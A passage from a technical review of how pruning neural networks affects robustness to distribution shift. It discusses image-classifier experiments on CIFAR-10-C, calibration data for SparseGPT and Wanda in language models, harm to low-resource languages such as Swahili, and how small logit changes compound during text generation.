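The pruned networks remained similar to the dense networks they came from. Liebenwein and colleagues took 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and blanked out all but the 10% of pixels that mattered most to a dense ResNet20. Networks pruned from that ResNet20 still classified these images confidently, but a separately trained ResNet20 did not. The researchers also added random noise to 1,000 images. The pruned networks agreed with the original network's labels more often than the separately trained network did, though the agreement declined as sparsity rose.

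A pruned network can disagree with its parent less often than a separately trained network does and still be less robust, because a small difference can consist mostly of new errors. Suppose the parent classifies 80 of 100 noisy images correctly. A separately trained network might get 10 of those wrong and 10 others right, so it disagrees with the parent on at least 20 images but has the same accuracy. A pruned network might get 8 of those 80 wrong and 4 others right. It disagrees with the parent less often, but its accuracy falls to 76%.

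Liebenwein and colleagues then added nine types of corruption to the training and retraining data and tested on the types they had left out. ResNet20 regained much of its prune potential, though for some of the new corruptions it remained low or varied widely between runs. The new corruptions came from the same four families as the ones in training (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), so the shift was fairly mild. Still, a sparse network evidently has enough weights to handle many corruptions if training includes similar ones. The researchers recommend against pruning where unexpected shifts may occur, and suggest moderate pruning where developers can anticipate some of them.

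### Pruning methods that raised robustness

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier negative results came from unsuitable pruning methods and from dense networks that were too small. They compared six methods on several image classifiers at five sparsities from 50% to 95%, training on CIFAR-10 and testing on CIFAR-10-C, which contains 15 types of corruption.

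| Method | Treatment of the weights | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train, remove the smallest weights once, train briefly | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Remove the smallest weights in steps during training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, reset the survivors to early values, repeat | Moderately higher |
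| Learning-rate rewinding | Train, prune, keep the survivors, repeat the training schedule | Moderately higher |
| Edge-popup | Leave random initial weights untrained and learn which to remove | Substantially higher |
| Biprop | As edge-popup, but with two-valued weights | Substantially higher |

The first two rows agree with the results of Hooker and colleagues, who used gradual magnitude pruning. The two rewinding methods also raised accuracy on ordinary images, so some of their gain on corrupted images is expected from the usual linear relationship between the two accuracies. Edge-popup and biprop sometimes lost a little accuracy on ordinary images but still did better on corrupted ones, which puts them above that line.

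These two methods, however, start with random weights and use the training data only to choose which ones to keep. They don't remove small weights from a trained dense network, so the $\delta$ in the earlier arguments has no counterpart. Their success shows that a very sparse network can be robust, but not that removing small weights from a trained network makes it more robust.

Rewinding removes small trained weights, but it also adds a lot of training. Diffenderfer and colleagues removed 20% of the surviving weights in each round, so reaching 95% sparsity takes about 14 rounds and nearly 15 full training runs. With learning-rate rewinding, the surviving weights keep their values between runs and benefit from all of that training. Jin and colleagues found that a dense network trained on the same long schedule could match a pruned one on ordinary test images. A comparison on corrupted images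 needs the same control, but the dense baselines here were not trained on the longer schedule. Extra training explains less about weight rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to early values each round, so the final weights come from a single run.

Diffenderfer and colleagues tested Conv8, a small convolutional network, by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images, ranging from broad bands to fine stripes. At 80% sparsity, edge-popup and biprop lowered the error by up to 50 points relative to the dense network for some patterns, while fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by up to 10 for others. But they trained the dense network with a different optimizer and without the weight decay used for all the pruned versions, so some of the 50-point reduction may come from the training settings.

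Their best single network was a WideResNet-18 pruned to 96% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding. Trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image, it scored 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, more than 2 points above a dense ResNeXt-29 also trained with AugMix. The two had different architectures, and the pruned network started out larger. A group of six such pruned networks reached 92.75% on corrupted images and 96.8% on ordinary ones, using 54 MB of memory. The previous best method scored 92.17% on corrupted images and 94.93% on ordinary ones, using 94 MB. These results make a good practical case for pruning a large network instead of training a small one, but they don't isolate the effect of pruning.

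The paper's theory doesn't isolate it either. It adapts earlier theorems to show that a sufficiently large random network probably contains a sparse subnetwork that closely imitates any given robust network. Such a subnetwork will be about as robust as the network it imitates, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be *more* robust. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why only some pruning methods improve robustness.

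### The same recipe with different results

Liebenwein and colleagues essentially used learning-rate rewinding to prune single weights. After every round, they kept the surviving weights and repeated the original training schedule. They concluded that pruning harms robustness, but Diffenderfer and colleagues found that this method improves it.

Diffenderfer and colleagues attribute the difference to network size. ResNet20 is small, and the much larger WRN16-8 lost almost none of its prune potential on corrupted images. But VGG16 is large too, and its prune potential fell from 98.0% to 80.9%, so size can't be the whole explanation.

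The two sets of results also contradict each other less than they seem. Prune potential measures only how far a network can be pruned before its accuracy falls by half a point. A network could gain 2 points on corrupted images at 60% sparsity and lose 1 at 95%. Its prune potential would be below 95%, which suggests that pruning hurts, even though moderate pruning helped. Averaging over corruptions can also obscure the effect of pruning, because gains on blur and fog can offset a loss on noise.

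None of these studies isolated the effect of removing weights. An experiment that did so would make a pruned copy of a trained network, give both networks the same further training, and compare how their performance changes on ordinary and corrupted images. Testing the pruned copy before further training would show the damage from removal alone, and comparing the two networks afterward would show how much of that damage training repairs.

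### Coarse patterns and fine detail

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined whether the type of shift explains when pruning helps. They used the six methods from *A Winning Hand* on three network architectures and sorted the corruptions by the spatial frequencies in the difference between the corrupted and original images. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail. Brightness, contrast and fog mainly changed low frequencies. Blur, pixelation and JPEG compression were in the middle range, and Gaussian, impulse and shot noise were in the high range.

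In-distribution accuracy was often a good predictor of accuracy under low-frequency shifts, regardless of the pruning method. In these cases, pruning mostly moved networks along the usual line relating the two accuracies. This relationship did not hold for several medium- and high-frequency corruptions, including pixelation and noise. For high-frequency corruptions, edge-popup and biprop made networks more robust, and sometimes the versions with lower in-distribution accuracy were more accurate on the corrupted images.

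Similarly, gradual pruning on ImageNet lowered accuracy under brightness changes, contrast changes and fog by about as much as ordinary accuracy would suggest, but by far more under noise. High-frequency corruption therefore produces the largest departures from what ordinary accuracy would suggest, though these can go in either direction, depending on the pruning method. Fridovich-Keil's study shares three authors with *A Winning Hand* and uses the same pruning methods on CIFAR-10, so it extends that work rather than independently confirming it.

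A natural shift may be quite different from artificial noise. CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible, differs from the original test set mainly in low frequencies. Experiments with artificial noise could therefore exaggerate both the harm and the benefit of pruning for photographs collected under new conditions.

Which inputs are unfamiliar also depends on the training data. Networks trained with added Gaussian noise did better on noisy test images, and networks trained with AugMix did better on defocus blur and changes in contrast. If a network was trained on noisy images, its performance on noise after pruning is weak evidence of how pruning affects unfamiliar inputs.

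Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for a property of the networks that could explain their robustness. The output's sensitivity to small changes in the image, rather than the weights, rarely predicted accuracy under a shift, although among networks pruned by rewinding, those with lower sensitivity were more accurate on medium-frequency corruptions. The researchers also measured how smoothly predictions changed as one image gradually turned into another. On low-frequency shifts, networks with smoother predictions between images of the same class tended to do better. No single property consistently explained robustness well across pruning methods and corruptions.

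### Removing layers that harm shifted inputs

Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, report improvements under distribution shift from removing entire layers of language models without retraining. A transformer layer takes its input $h$ and adds an update to it:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + u(h)$$

Removing the layer deletes $u(h)$ and passes $h$ on unchanged. The method, TALE, tests removing each layer in turn and deletes the one whose removal most improves validation accuracy. It repeats this until no removal improves that accuracy.

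Sharma and colleagues first trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch, so that they knew exactly what data it was trained on. Each prompt contained points from a line $y = ax + b$, and the model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. In training, $a$ and $b$ lay between −1 and 1. They then tested the model on lines with coefficients between −2 and 2. Removing layers chosen for this wider range lowered the mean squared error there from 0.0405 to 0.0344, but raised it from 0.000008 to 0.0118 on lines from the training range. The increase was about twice as large as the improvement.

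They then tested Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning it on mathematics. Removing layers never improved its score of 87.5% on MATH500, which they treat as the in-distribution test. But it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1% on mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 83.7% to 86.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Models specialised in programming and a mathematics model with 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

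The distinction between in-distribution and OOD inputs is less clear for these models. For the 120-billion-parameter model, the paper's text describes the MMLU mathematics questions as in-distribution, but its results table lists them as OOD. The 8B programming specialist also scored 43.0% on those questions before pruning, well above the mathematics specialist. So the mathematics specialist may have struggled partly because of the exam's format, and removing layers may have undone some side effects of fine-tuning.

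TALE also differs from magnitude pruning in that it removes whole layers, including their large weights, and chooses them by their effect on accuracy. The most important difference is that it uses labelled validation examples from the shifted task, which magnitude pruning does not. Removing the most harmful layers can therefore improve accuracy on a task even if removing small weights or random layers would reduce it. The lack of improvement on familiar tasks is less surprising given that fine-tuning had just adjusted every layer to do well on them.

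Sharma and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the internal representations of words in a prompt were farther apart for MMLU questions than for MATH500 questions from about layer 14 onwards. Removing layers 10, 21, 22, 24 and 25 brought the MMLU distances closer to the MATH500 distances. Pruning can also increase the distances, as it did when they trained a small model on one range of lines and tested it on another that produced smaller distances.

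They also found that a layer can affect some inputs much more than others. A linear approximation of layer 3 typically lengthened representations by a factor of 1.22 on mathematics questions and 8.49 on questions about religion. Removing such a layer would shift the features much more on the religion questions. But layer 3 was not among the five layers whose removal improved the MMLU score, so strong amplification alone doesn't make a layer harmful.

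One causal test left layer 23 in place and added a linear map that approximately reversed the layer's effect. Accuracy on high-school mathematics questions rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, close to the 37.8% reached by removing the layer. However, reversing a layer's effect is nearly the same as removing the layer, so the result is stronger evidence that the linear approximation is accurate than that the change in distances caused the improvement.

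### Choosing weights that work across domains

*TAPIOCA* relies on examples from the shifted task, which developers often lack. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) addresses domain generalization, in which a model trains on several known domains and must perform well on a new one. It proposes a way to choose which weights to prune without any data from the new domain.

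Their method compares the gradients of the loss for each training domain. Suppose the domains are photographs, paintings and sketches, and increasing a given weight would reduce the loss on photographs and paintings but raise it on sketches. The gradients then have the same sign for one pair of domains and opposite signs for the other two pairs. Sazdar and colleagues treat opposite signs as evidence that the weight encodes something specific to a domain. Weights whose gradients have the same sign across domains get more protection from pruning, regardless of their size. The method gradually learns a probability of keeping each weight, then removes the weights whose probability is below one half.

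Sazdar and colleagues tested their pruned networks on five benchmarks. At 40% sparsity, the pruned networks were more accurate on unseen domains than the dense ones. At 80%, they kept more than 98% of the dense networks' accuracy and did considerably better than networks pruned by magnitude. For a dense accuracy of 65%, that would be a loss of less than 1.3 points. These figures cover only unseen domains, so they don't show whether pruning affected those domains more or less than the training ones.

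A large weight may encode a coincidental cue, such as a background that appears in only one domain, and magnitude pruning will keep it. Selecting weights by whether their gradients agree across domains is intended to remove such weights. In the earlier ridge example, deleting a weight on an irrelevant cue halved the error on unfamiliar inputs. The method can still fail if all the training domains share the same misleading cue, because the gradients will then agree.

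### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The best response to an image from an unseen class is to flag it. Pruning can make this easier for the same reason that it can shift unfamiliar features so much. Even if pruning changes what the network computes for an X-ray, a detector can flag the X-ray as long as its score differs from those of images in the training classes.

A detector can accept an input when the network's highest class score exceeds a threshold. Suppose this score is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on familiar images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 on unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 6.7 then accepts 95% of the familiar images and 25% of the unfamiliar ones.

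Suppose that much of the score's variation on unfamiliar images comes from units that are almost inactive on familiar ones. Deleting those units' weights leaves the scores on familiar images almost unchanged but reduces the standard deviation on unfamiliar images from 4 to 2. With the same threshold, the detector wrongly accepts only 9% of unfamiliar images. If the deleted contributions average zero and are independent of the rest, the mean squared shift in the score is 12 on unfamiliar images and close to zero on familiar ones.

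Pruning also caused a large shift in Sun and Li's DICE, which helped detection by removing noise from the scores of unfamiliar images. Zhu and colleagues' forgetting mask instead improved detection by making the network forget atypical training images. Other detectors compare dense and pruned features and use the shift between them as the signal.

Pruning that helps a detector could still harm classification. Units that respond weakly to clean photographs of dogs may help the network recognise a dog in fog. Deleting their weights would then lower accuracy on dogs in fog while making X-rays easier to reject. The same pruning could therefore be correctly judged helpful in a study that measures only detection and harmful in one that measures only accuracy.

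Pruning can also raise the scores of unfamiliar inputs. In the minimum-norm example, deleting the smaller weight changed the response to an unfamiliar input from zero to −0.192. With the signs of the weights reversed, the response would rise to +0.192. If many such increases add to the score of one class, the pruned network will become more confident about inputs it should reject. DICE and the forgetting mask also choose weights differently from magnitude pruning, so their success doesn't imply that removing the smallest weights will improve detection.

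## Language models: calibration data, rare facts and low-resource languages

Developers mostly prune language models with billions of weights in one shot, without retraining, because retraining is usually too expensive. Magnitude pruning does badly without retraining. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that magnitude pruning preserved the accuracy of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, only up to 10% sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. The paper's own method, also called SparseGPT, reached 60% with little loss. SparseGPT and a simpler method called Wanda choose which weights to remove by running the model on a small sample of text, the calibration data. The model may therefore lose more accuracy on text that is unlike the sample.

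### How SparseGPT and Wanda choose weights

SparseGPT prunes one layer at a time. Let $X$ hold the layer's inputs for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the calibration text. The method looks for a sparse matrix $\hat W$ that minimises

$$\lVert WX - \hat W X \rVert^2$$

which is the total squared change in the layer's output. Divided by the number of tokens, this is the trace formula with the second-moment matrix of the calibration text.

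Finding the best $\hat W$ is infeasible for a large layer, so SparseGPT approximates it. It works through the columns of the matrix in order, deletes some weights, and adjusts the weights in later columns to compensate. If all of a neuron's other weights could adjust, deleting weight $w_m$ would cost

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad H = XX^\top$$

and SparseGPT uses a version of this formula to pick the cheapest weights in each block of 128 columns.

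Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which leaves the surviving weights alone. It scores the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ by

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squares over all calibration tokens. Each neuron then loses the same share of its weights, lowest scores first. The squared score is exactly how much deleting that weight alone would change the neuron's output on the calibration text. SparseGPT's cost reduces to the same quantity if the inputs are uncorrelated. Sun and colleagues compare their rule to Optimal Brain Damage, with the error in a layer's output replacing the training error.

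In large language models, a few hidden features are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of these features can affect the output more than a large weight elsewhere. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the dense LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0% on seven tasks. At 50% sparsity, it scored 54.9% with SparseGPT, 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. LLaMA-65B lost far less, falling from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda. SparseGPT and Wanda used the same 128 passages from C4, a collection of English web pages, as calibration data.

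### Weights that are idle on the calibration text

A hypothetical neuron has weights 0.3 and 0.9, and its two inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero. The input with weight 0.3 has a mean square of 1 in both English and Swahili. The input with weight 0.9 has a mean square of 0.01 in English and 1 in Swahili.

Given two weights of 0.3 and 0.9, magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity removes the 0.3 weight. Wanda scores each weight by its magnitude times the norm of its input activations on the calibration text. With English calibration text, the scores are proportional to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so Wanda removes the 0.9 weight.

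| Pruning method | Weight removed | Mean squared shift, English | Mean squared shift, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Wanda, English calibration | 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.81 |
| Wanda, half English and half Swahili | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Magnitude pruning causes the same shift on English and Swahili here. Wanda reduces the shift on English to less than a tenth of that size, but its shift on Swahili is a hundred times as large as its shift on English. Adding Swahili to the calibration text removes this difference but increases the shift on English. Swahili must make up more than about 10% of the text, because otherwise Wanda prunes the larger weight.

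In the extreme case, an input feature is zero throughout the calibration text. All its weights then score zero, so Wanda removes them first, including large ones that magnitude pruning would keep.

SparseGPT's adjustments to the remaining weights can also introduce errors outside the calibration text. Suppose the same neuron's two inputs, with weights 0.3 and 0.9, are always equal on the calibration text. SparseGPT can delete the first weight and raise the second to 1.2 without changing the output on that text. In a domain where only the second input is active, an input of 1 now produces 1.2 instead of 0.9. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second would have caused no error in this domain, but an error of 0.3 on the calibration text when both inputs are 1.

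The asymmetry arises partly because the pruning objective counts errors only on the calibration text. But the error on other text isn't necessarily higher. As with low-contrast images, the shift is smaller when a domain's inputs are the same but weaker.

### Changing the calibration text

If the objective matters in practice, changing the calibration text should change which text the pruned model handles worst. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) compares two calibration texts for LLaMA2-7B, pruned to half its size with FLAP, an existing structured method. The texts were WikiText2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank.

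| Calibration text | Perplexity on WikiText2 | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 42.81 | 152.49 | 41.52% |
| Penn Treebank | 63.87 | 119.61 | 40.55% |

On each corpus, the model calibrated on that corpus had the lowest perplexity. Calibrating on the other corpus raised perplexity by 49% on WikiText2 and by 27% on the Penn Treebank. These are large effects for a fairly modest mismatch, since both corpora are in English. But average accuracy on downstream tasks changed by only about 1 point.

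Adding a second calibration corpus can also help on text that doesn't exactly match either one. When the paper's method used C4 alongside WikiText2, perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 152.49 to 136.11 and average accuracy rose to 46.61%. Simply averaging the scores from two corpora, or merging the corpora, fitted those corpora better but did not improve generalization.

*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each of the model's mixture-of-experts layers contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers removed whole experts, choosing which to keep by how well the pruned layer reproduced its original output on the calibration text. For that text, they compared C4 with MATH, a set of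 competition problems, and with a private collection of Traditional Chinese text from many domains.

| Calibration text | MathQA (mathematics) | MMLU (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| MATH | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% |
| Private Chinese text | 40.5% | 61.1% |

Calibrating on mathematics gave the best mathematics score, 1.9 points above C4, but lowered the score on the broader exam by 3.2 points. All three pruned models beat the dense one on both tests, so the choice of calibration text affected only how much they improved. The Chinese text did nearly as well as the best alternative on each of these English tests, which suggests that its variety mattered more than its language.

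When researchers removed a moderate share of experts, calibration on English text worked about as well as possible across English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. When they removed more, accuracy fell faster if the calibration and test languages differed. All seven languages have a lot of text online, so these results may not hold for a language with less, such as Swahili. They may also not apply to pruning single weights, because removing an expert is a much coarser change and one expert can replace another with a similar function.

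Matching the calibration text to the task is not always best. *Frequency Matters* (2026), a study of calibration data for pruning and quantization, found that compressed models scored higher on a Spanish version of MMLU when calibrated on Chinese text than when calibrated on Spanish text. On two Chinese tests, Spanish calibration often gave the highest scores. By contrast, *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), which covers only quantization, found that calibrating in the evaluation language gave the largest improvements for individual languages.

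The two findings may differ partly because they rely on different metrics. *Calibrating Beyond English* reports gains in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts every token in a text. Those predictions depend directly on the activations that calibration is meant to preserve. A multiple-choice exam tests whether one option still scores higher than a few others, and many changes in the activations don't change that order. The comparison in *GPrune-LLM* shows the same contrast within one model, with large differences in perplexity and a small one in accuracy.

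The effect of calibration data also varies by task. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) averaged results over three pruning methods and sparsities of 25% and 50%, and found that calibration data made a large difference to sentiment classification of reviews and to a set of easy science questions, but little difference to some other tasks. For models that solve problems through long written reasoning, *Think Before You Prune* (2025) argues that calibration data should reflect the text they generate while reasoning. Web text may make little use of some weights that a model needs partway through a proof.

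### Languages with little training data

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference between languages. They pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and tested it on TyDiQA, a set of questions about short passages in many languages. When the model had to write the answer itself, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

Swahili was presumably in the long tail of the model's training data, and it was also absent from the English calibration text. We can separate these two possible causes of harm by changing only the calibration text. When Wen and colleagues calibrated on text in each language, they recovered much of the lost accuracy, and a balanced mixture of nine languages also helped. Some of the harm to Swahili therefore came from the choice of calibration text, as in the two-weight example.

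Mixed calibration text doesn't remove the problem. Choenni and Titov (2025), in *M-Wanda*, pruned six language models with Wanda, using 16 English passages and 8 from each of 14 other languages. Across three sizes of Llama 3, perplexity already rose substantially between 45% and 50% sparsity, especially in under-represented languages. On downstream tasks, Llama models pruned to 50% did no better than smaller dense ones. For example, the pruned 8B model did not outperform the dense 3B model. English showed no such deterioration when the calibration text was entirely English.

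One possible reason is dilution. Eight passages out of 128 are about 6% of the calibration text, below the 10% needed in the two-weight example to save a weight that only Swahili uses. Choenni and Titov suspected something similar and changed Wanda in two main ways. Their method, M-Wanda, gives extra protection to weights on inputs whose average activation differs strongly between languages. It also removes fewer weights from layers where different languages produce similar activations.

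For Llama 3 8B at 50% sparsity, M-Wanda's changes lowered average perplexity from 19.59 to 18.57. The dense model's perplexity is 11.38, so the changes undid about an eighth of the increase caused by pruning. Most of the gain came from spreading the sparsity differently across layers, which alone lowered perplexity to 18.61. Protecting language-specific inputs lowered it by only another 0.04. If the main problem were the pruning of weights that are idle except in particular languages, we would expect this protection to help more, though M-Wanda may be a poor way of finding those weights. M-Wanda also lowered average perplexity from 20.09 to 18.98 in 15 languages that were not in the calibration text.

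Magnitude pruning is a useful control because it uses no calibration text. Choenni and Titov found that it kept the Llama models' perplexity reasonable in English but raised it sharply in other languages. Llama 3 8B's average perplexity reached 403, about twenty times its average with Wanda. A bias towards English can therefore arise without any English calibration data, and in these models Wanda with mixed calibration text reduced the damage. OLMo-7B was trained mainly on English, yet magnitude pruning did it much less harm, with an average perplexity of 33.55. The scarcity of a language in the training data therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself either.

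Raw perplexities can't show which language pruning harms most, because languages split into tokens differently and some tokens are easier to predict. After pruning with Wanda, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 25.16 on English, higher than the 15-language average of 19.59, although these models perform best in English. Measuring the harm requires comparing the pruned model's perplexity on each language with the dense model's perplexity on the same language.

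*The Low-Resource Double Bind* (Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker, 2021), an older study of translation, found a similar pattern for rare languages and rare sentences. It applied magnitude pruning to models that translate from English into Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and German. When training data were scarce, pruning preserved the translation of frequent sentences but harmed infrequent ones. However, it also made the models more robust to distribution shift, especially on test sets very different from the training data.

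*What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* (Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues, 2022) reported that compression barely changed average translation quality across many languages but lowered it significantly for under-represented ones. The harm did not grow steadily as training data became scarcer, since some languages with a moderate amount of data improved. The researchers attribute this improvement to the removal of noisy memorization.

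### Recalling facts and doing difficult tasks

Facts may also belong to the long tail, since a model may have read a given fact only a few times. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) separated the recall of facts learned in training from the use of information given in the prompt. Removing more than 30% of the weights significantly reduced recall, but models could lose 60% to 70% and still largely keep the ability to find an answer in a supplied text or learn a pattern from examples.

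They also compared dense models of different sizes and found the same difference. The smaller models had no weights removed, so the loss of recall doesn't require pruning to target the weights that store facts. A simpler explanation is that storing many separate facts takes more capacity than applying a general procedure to a prompt. This fits Feldman's argument about memorization, but the main comparison is between recall and reading, so it doesn't show whether rare facts disappear before common ones.

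Pruning also harms a model's ability to read a prompt more in some languages than in others. Wen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer to each question, so it didn't have to recall the answer, but its accuracy in Swahili still fell by 21 points at 50% sparsity.

Yin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that the small weights of a pre-trained language model hold knowledge that difficult tasks require. As magnitude pruning removed more weights, performance fell more on harder tasks, and further training on the task did not fully restore it. Quantization did not produce the same clear pattern.

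This evidence concerns difficult tasks, which needn't involve rare inputs. A long arithmetic problem, for example, may contain only common words and numbers. Damage to any of the network's weights might also reduce performance more on difficult tasks than on easy ones. To show that small weights have a special role, researchers would have to find a group of small weights and a group of large weights whose removal reduces performance equally on easy tasks, then compare the effects on difficult ones.

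### How small changes grow in the output

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, explain some failures of pruned language models without any distribution shift in the prompt. They follow the effect of pruning through three stages. A language model first computes hidden features, then multiplies them by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities,

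$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability is spread. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose pruning changes logit $i$ by a small amount $d_i$, and let $m$ be the average of these changes, with each token weighted by its old probability. He and colleagues show that the distance between the old and new probabilities is then approximately

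$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_i p_i\,(d_i - m)^2$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Likely tokens count for more in the sum. The formula subtracts $m$ because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the logit changes matter.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 20.0 and 19.6, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The two probabilities are then about 60% and 40%. If pruning changes the logits to 19.8 and 20.0, the cosine similarity between the old and new logits is above 0.999, but the probabilities become about 45% and 55%. A model that always picks the most likely token would now choose the second token instead of the first.

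In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, He and colleagues pruned one layer at a time, keeping the rest dense. The hidden features and logits stayed very similar for most layers, but the probabilities often changed a lot. They mostly removed entire attention or fully connected layers, and found similar behaviour when they removed single weights.

Part of this apparent amplification may come from using cosine similarity, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the logits' similarity but not the softmax probabilities. Subtracting 19 from every logit in the example lowers their similarity to 0.94. The probabilities still have a similarity of 0.96, so by this measure they have changed slightly less than the logits. The preferred word changes with or without the subtraction.

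The change can then grow as the model generates text. The pruned and unpruned models read the same prompt, so their features are most alike for the first generated token. Once they choose different tokens, they continue from different texts. If a pruned model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, it would finish a 100-token answer without an error only 37% of the time.

This predicts that pruning should harm written answers more than multiple-choice ones. He et al. found this pattern when they removed eight layers of one type from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table includes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing.

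| Layers removed | Average, multiple choice | Average, written answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 22.3% | 48.4% |
| 8 attention layers | 69.8% | 13.2% | 36.2% |
| 8 fully connected layers | 64.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these multiple-choice tests and close to zero on the written ones. Allowing for that, removing the fully connected layers still cost the model only about a sixth of its advantage over guessing on multiple choice, compared with nearly all of its score on written answers. (TAPIOCA improved some scores by removing layers, but it selected them using answers from the target task.)

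Wen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing the same questions as multiple choice and as written answers. Of the questions that the dense Qwen3-8B answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. For these questions, the first token of the correct answer typically still ranked third or fourth. Across languages, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose the most likely token. When the model gave ten varied answers, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

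Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between the dense and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5, so most of the ability that seemed lost was still available. Sampling ten answers recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, so pruning may have done more lasting damage in those two languages. The smaller Qwen3 models also lost accuracy on multiple choice, which again suggests that the correct answer had become harder to identify as well as to write.

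The account of He and colleagues doesn't by itself explain the difference between English and Swahili, because the format was the same in both languages. They did not vary the distribution of the prompts. The mathematics and programming problems in their written tests also differ from the C4 text used for calibration, so this mismatch may have contributed to those failures too.

But the account can explain the difference between languages if the dense model was less certain in Swahili. Suppose the correct token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 3 in English and by 0.3 in Swahili. If pruning reduces both leads by 0.5, the English answer stays the same and the Swahili one changes. Pruning would then do more harm in Swahili because the language is harder for the model. It would probably be harder because it was rare in training, but the weights for Swahili would not need to be small or inactive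 on English text.

The number of tokens could also matter. Tokenizers often split words in less common languages into more pieces, which gives the pruned model more chances to make an error. If each token independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, a 5-token answer is entirely correct 86% of the time and a 15-token answer 63% of the time.

Calibration must still play some part, since changing the calibration text changed the results on the same questions. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, multilingual calibration raised accuracy in both formats but barely changed the gap between them, which went from 43.8 points to 43.6. The choice of calibration text and the growth of errors in the output therefore look like largely separate problems. To measure how much harm is left for rarity to explain, researchers could calibrate on text that covers English and Swahili equally, then compare questions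 in the two languages on which the dense model is equally certain and whose answers have the same number of tokens.
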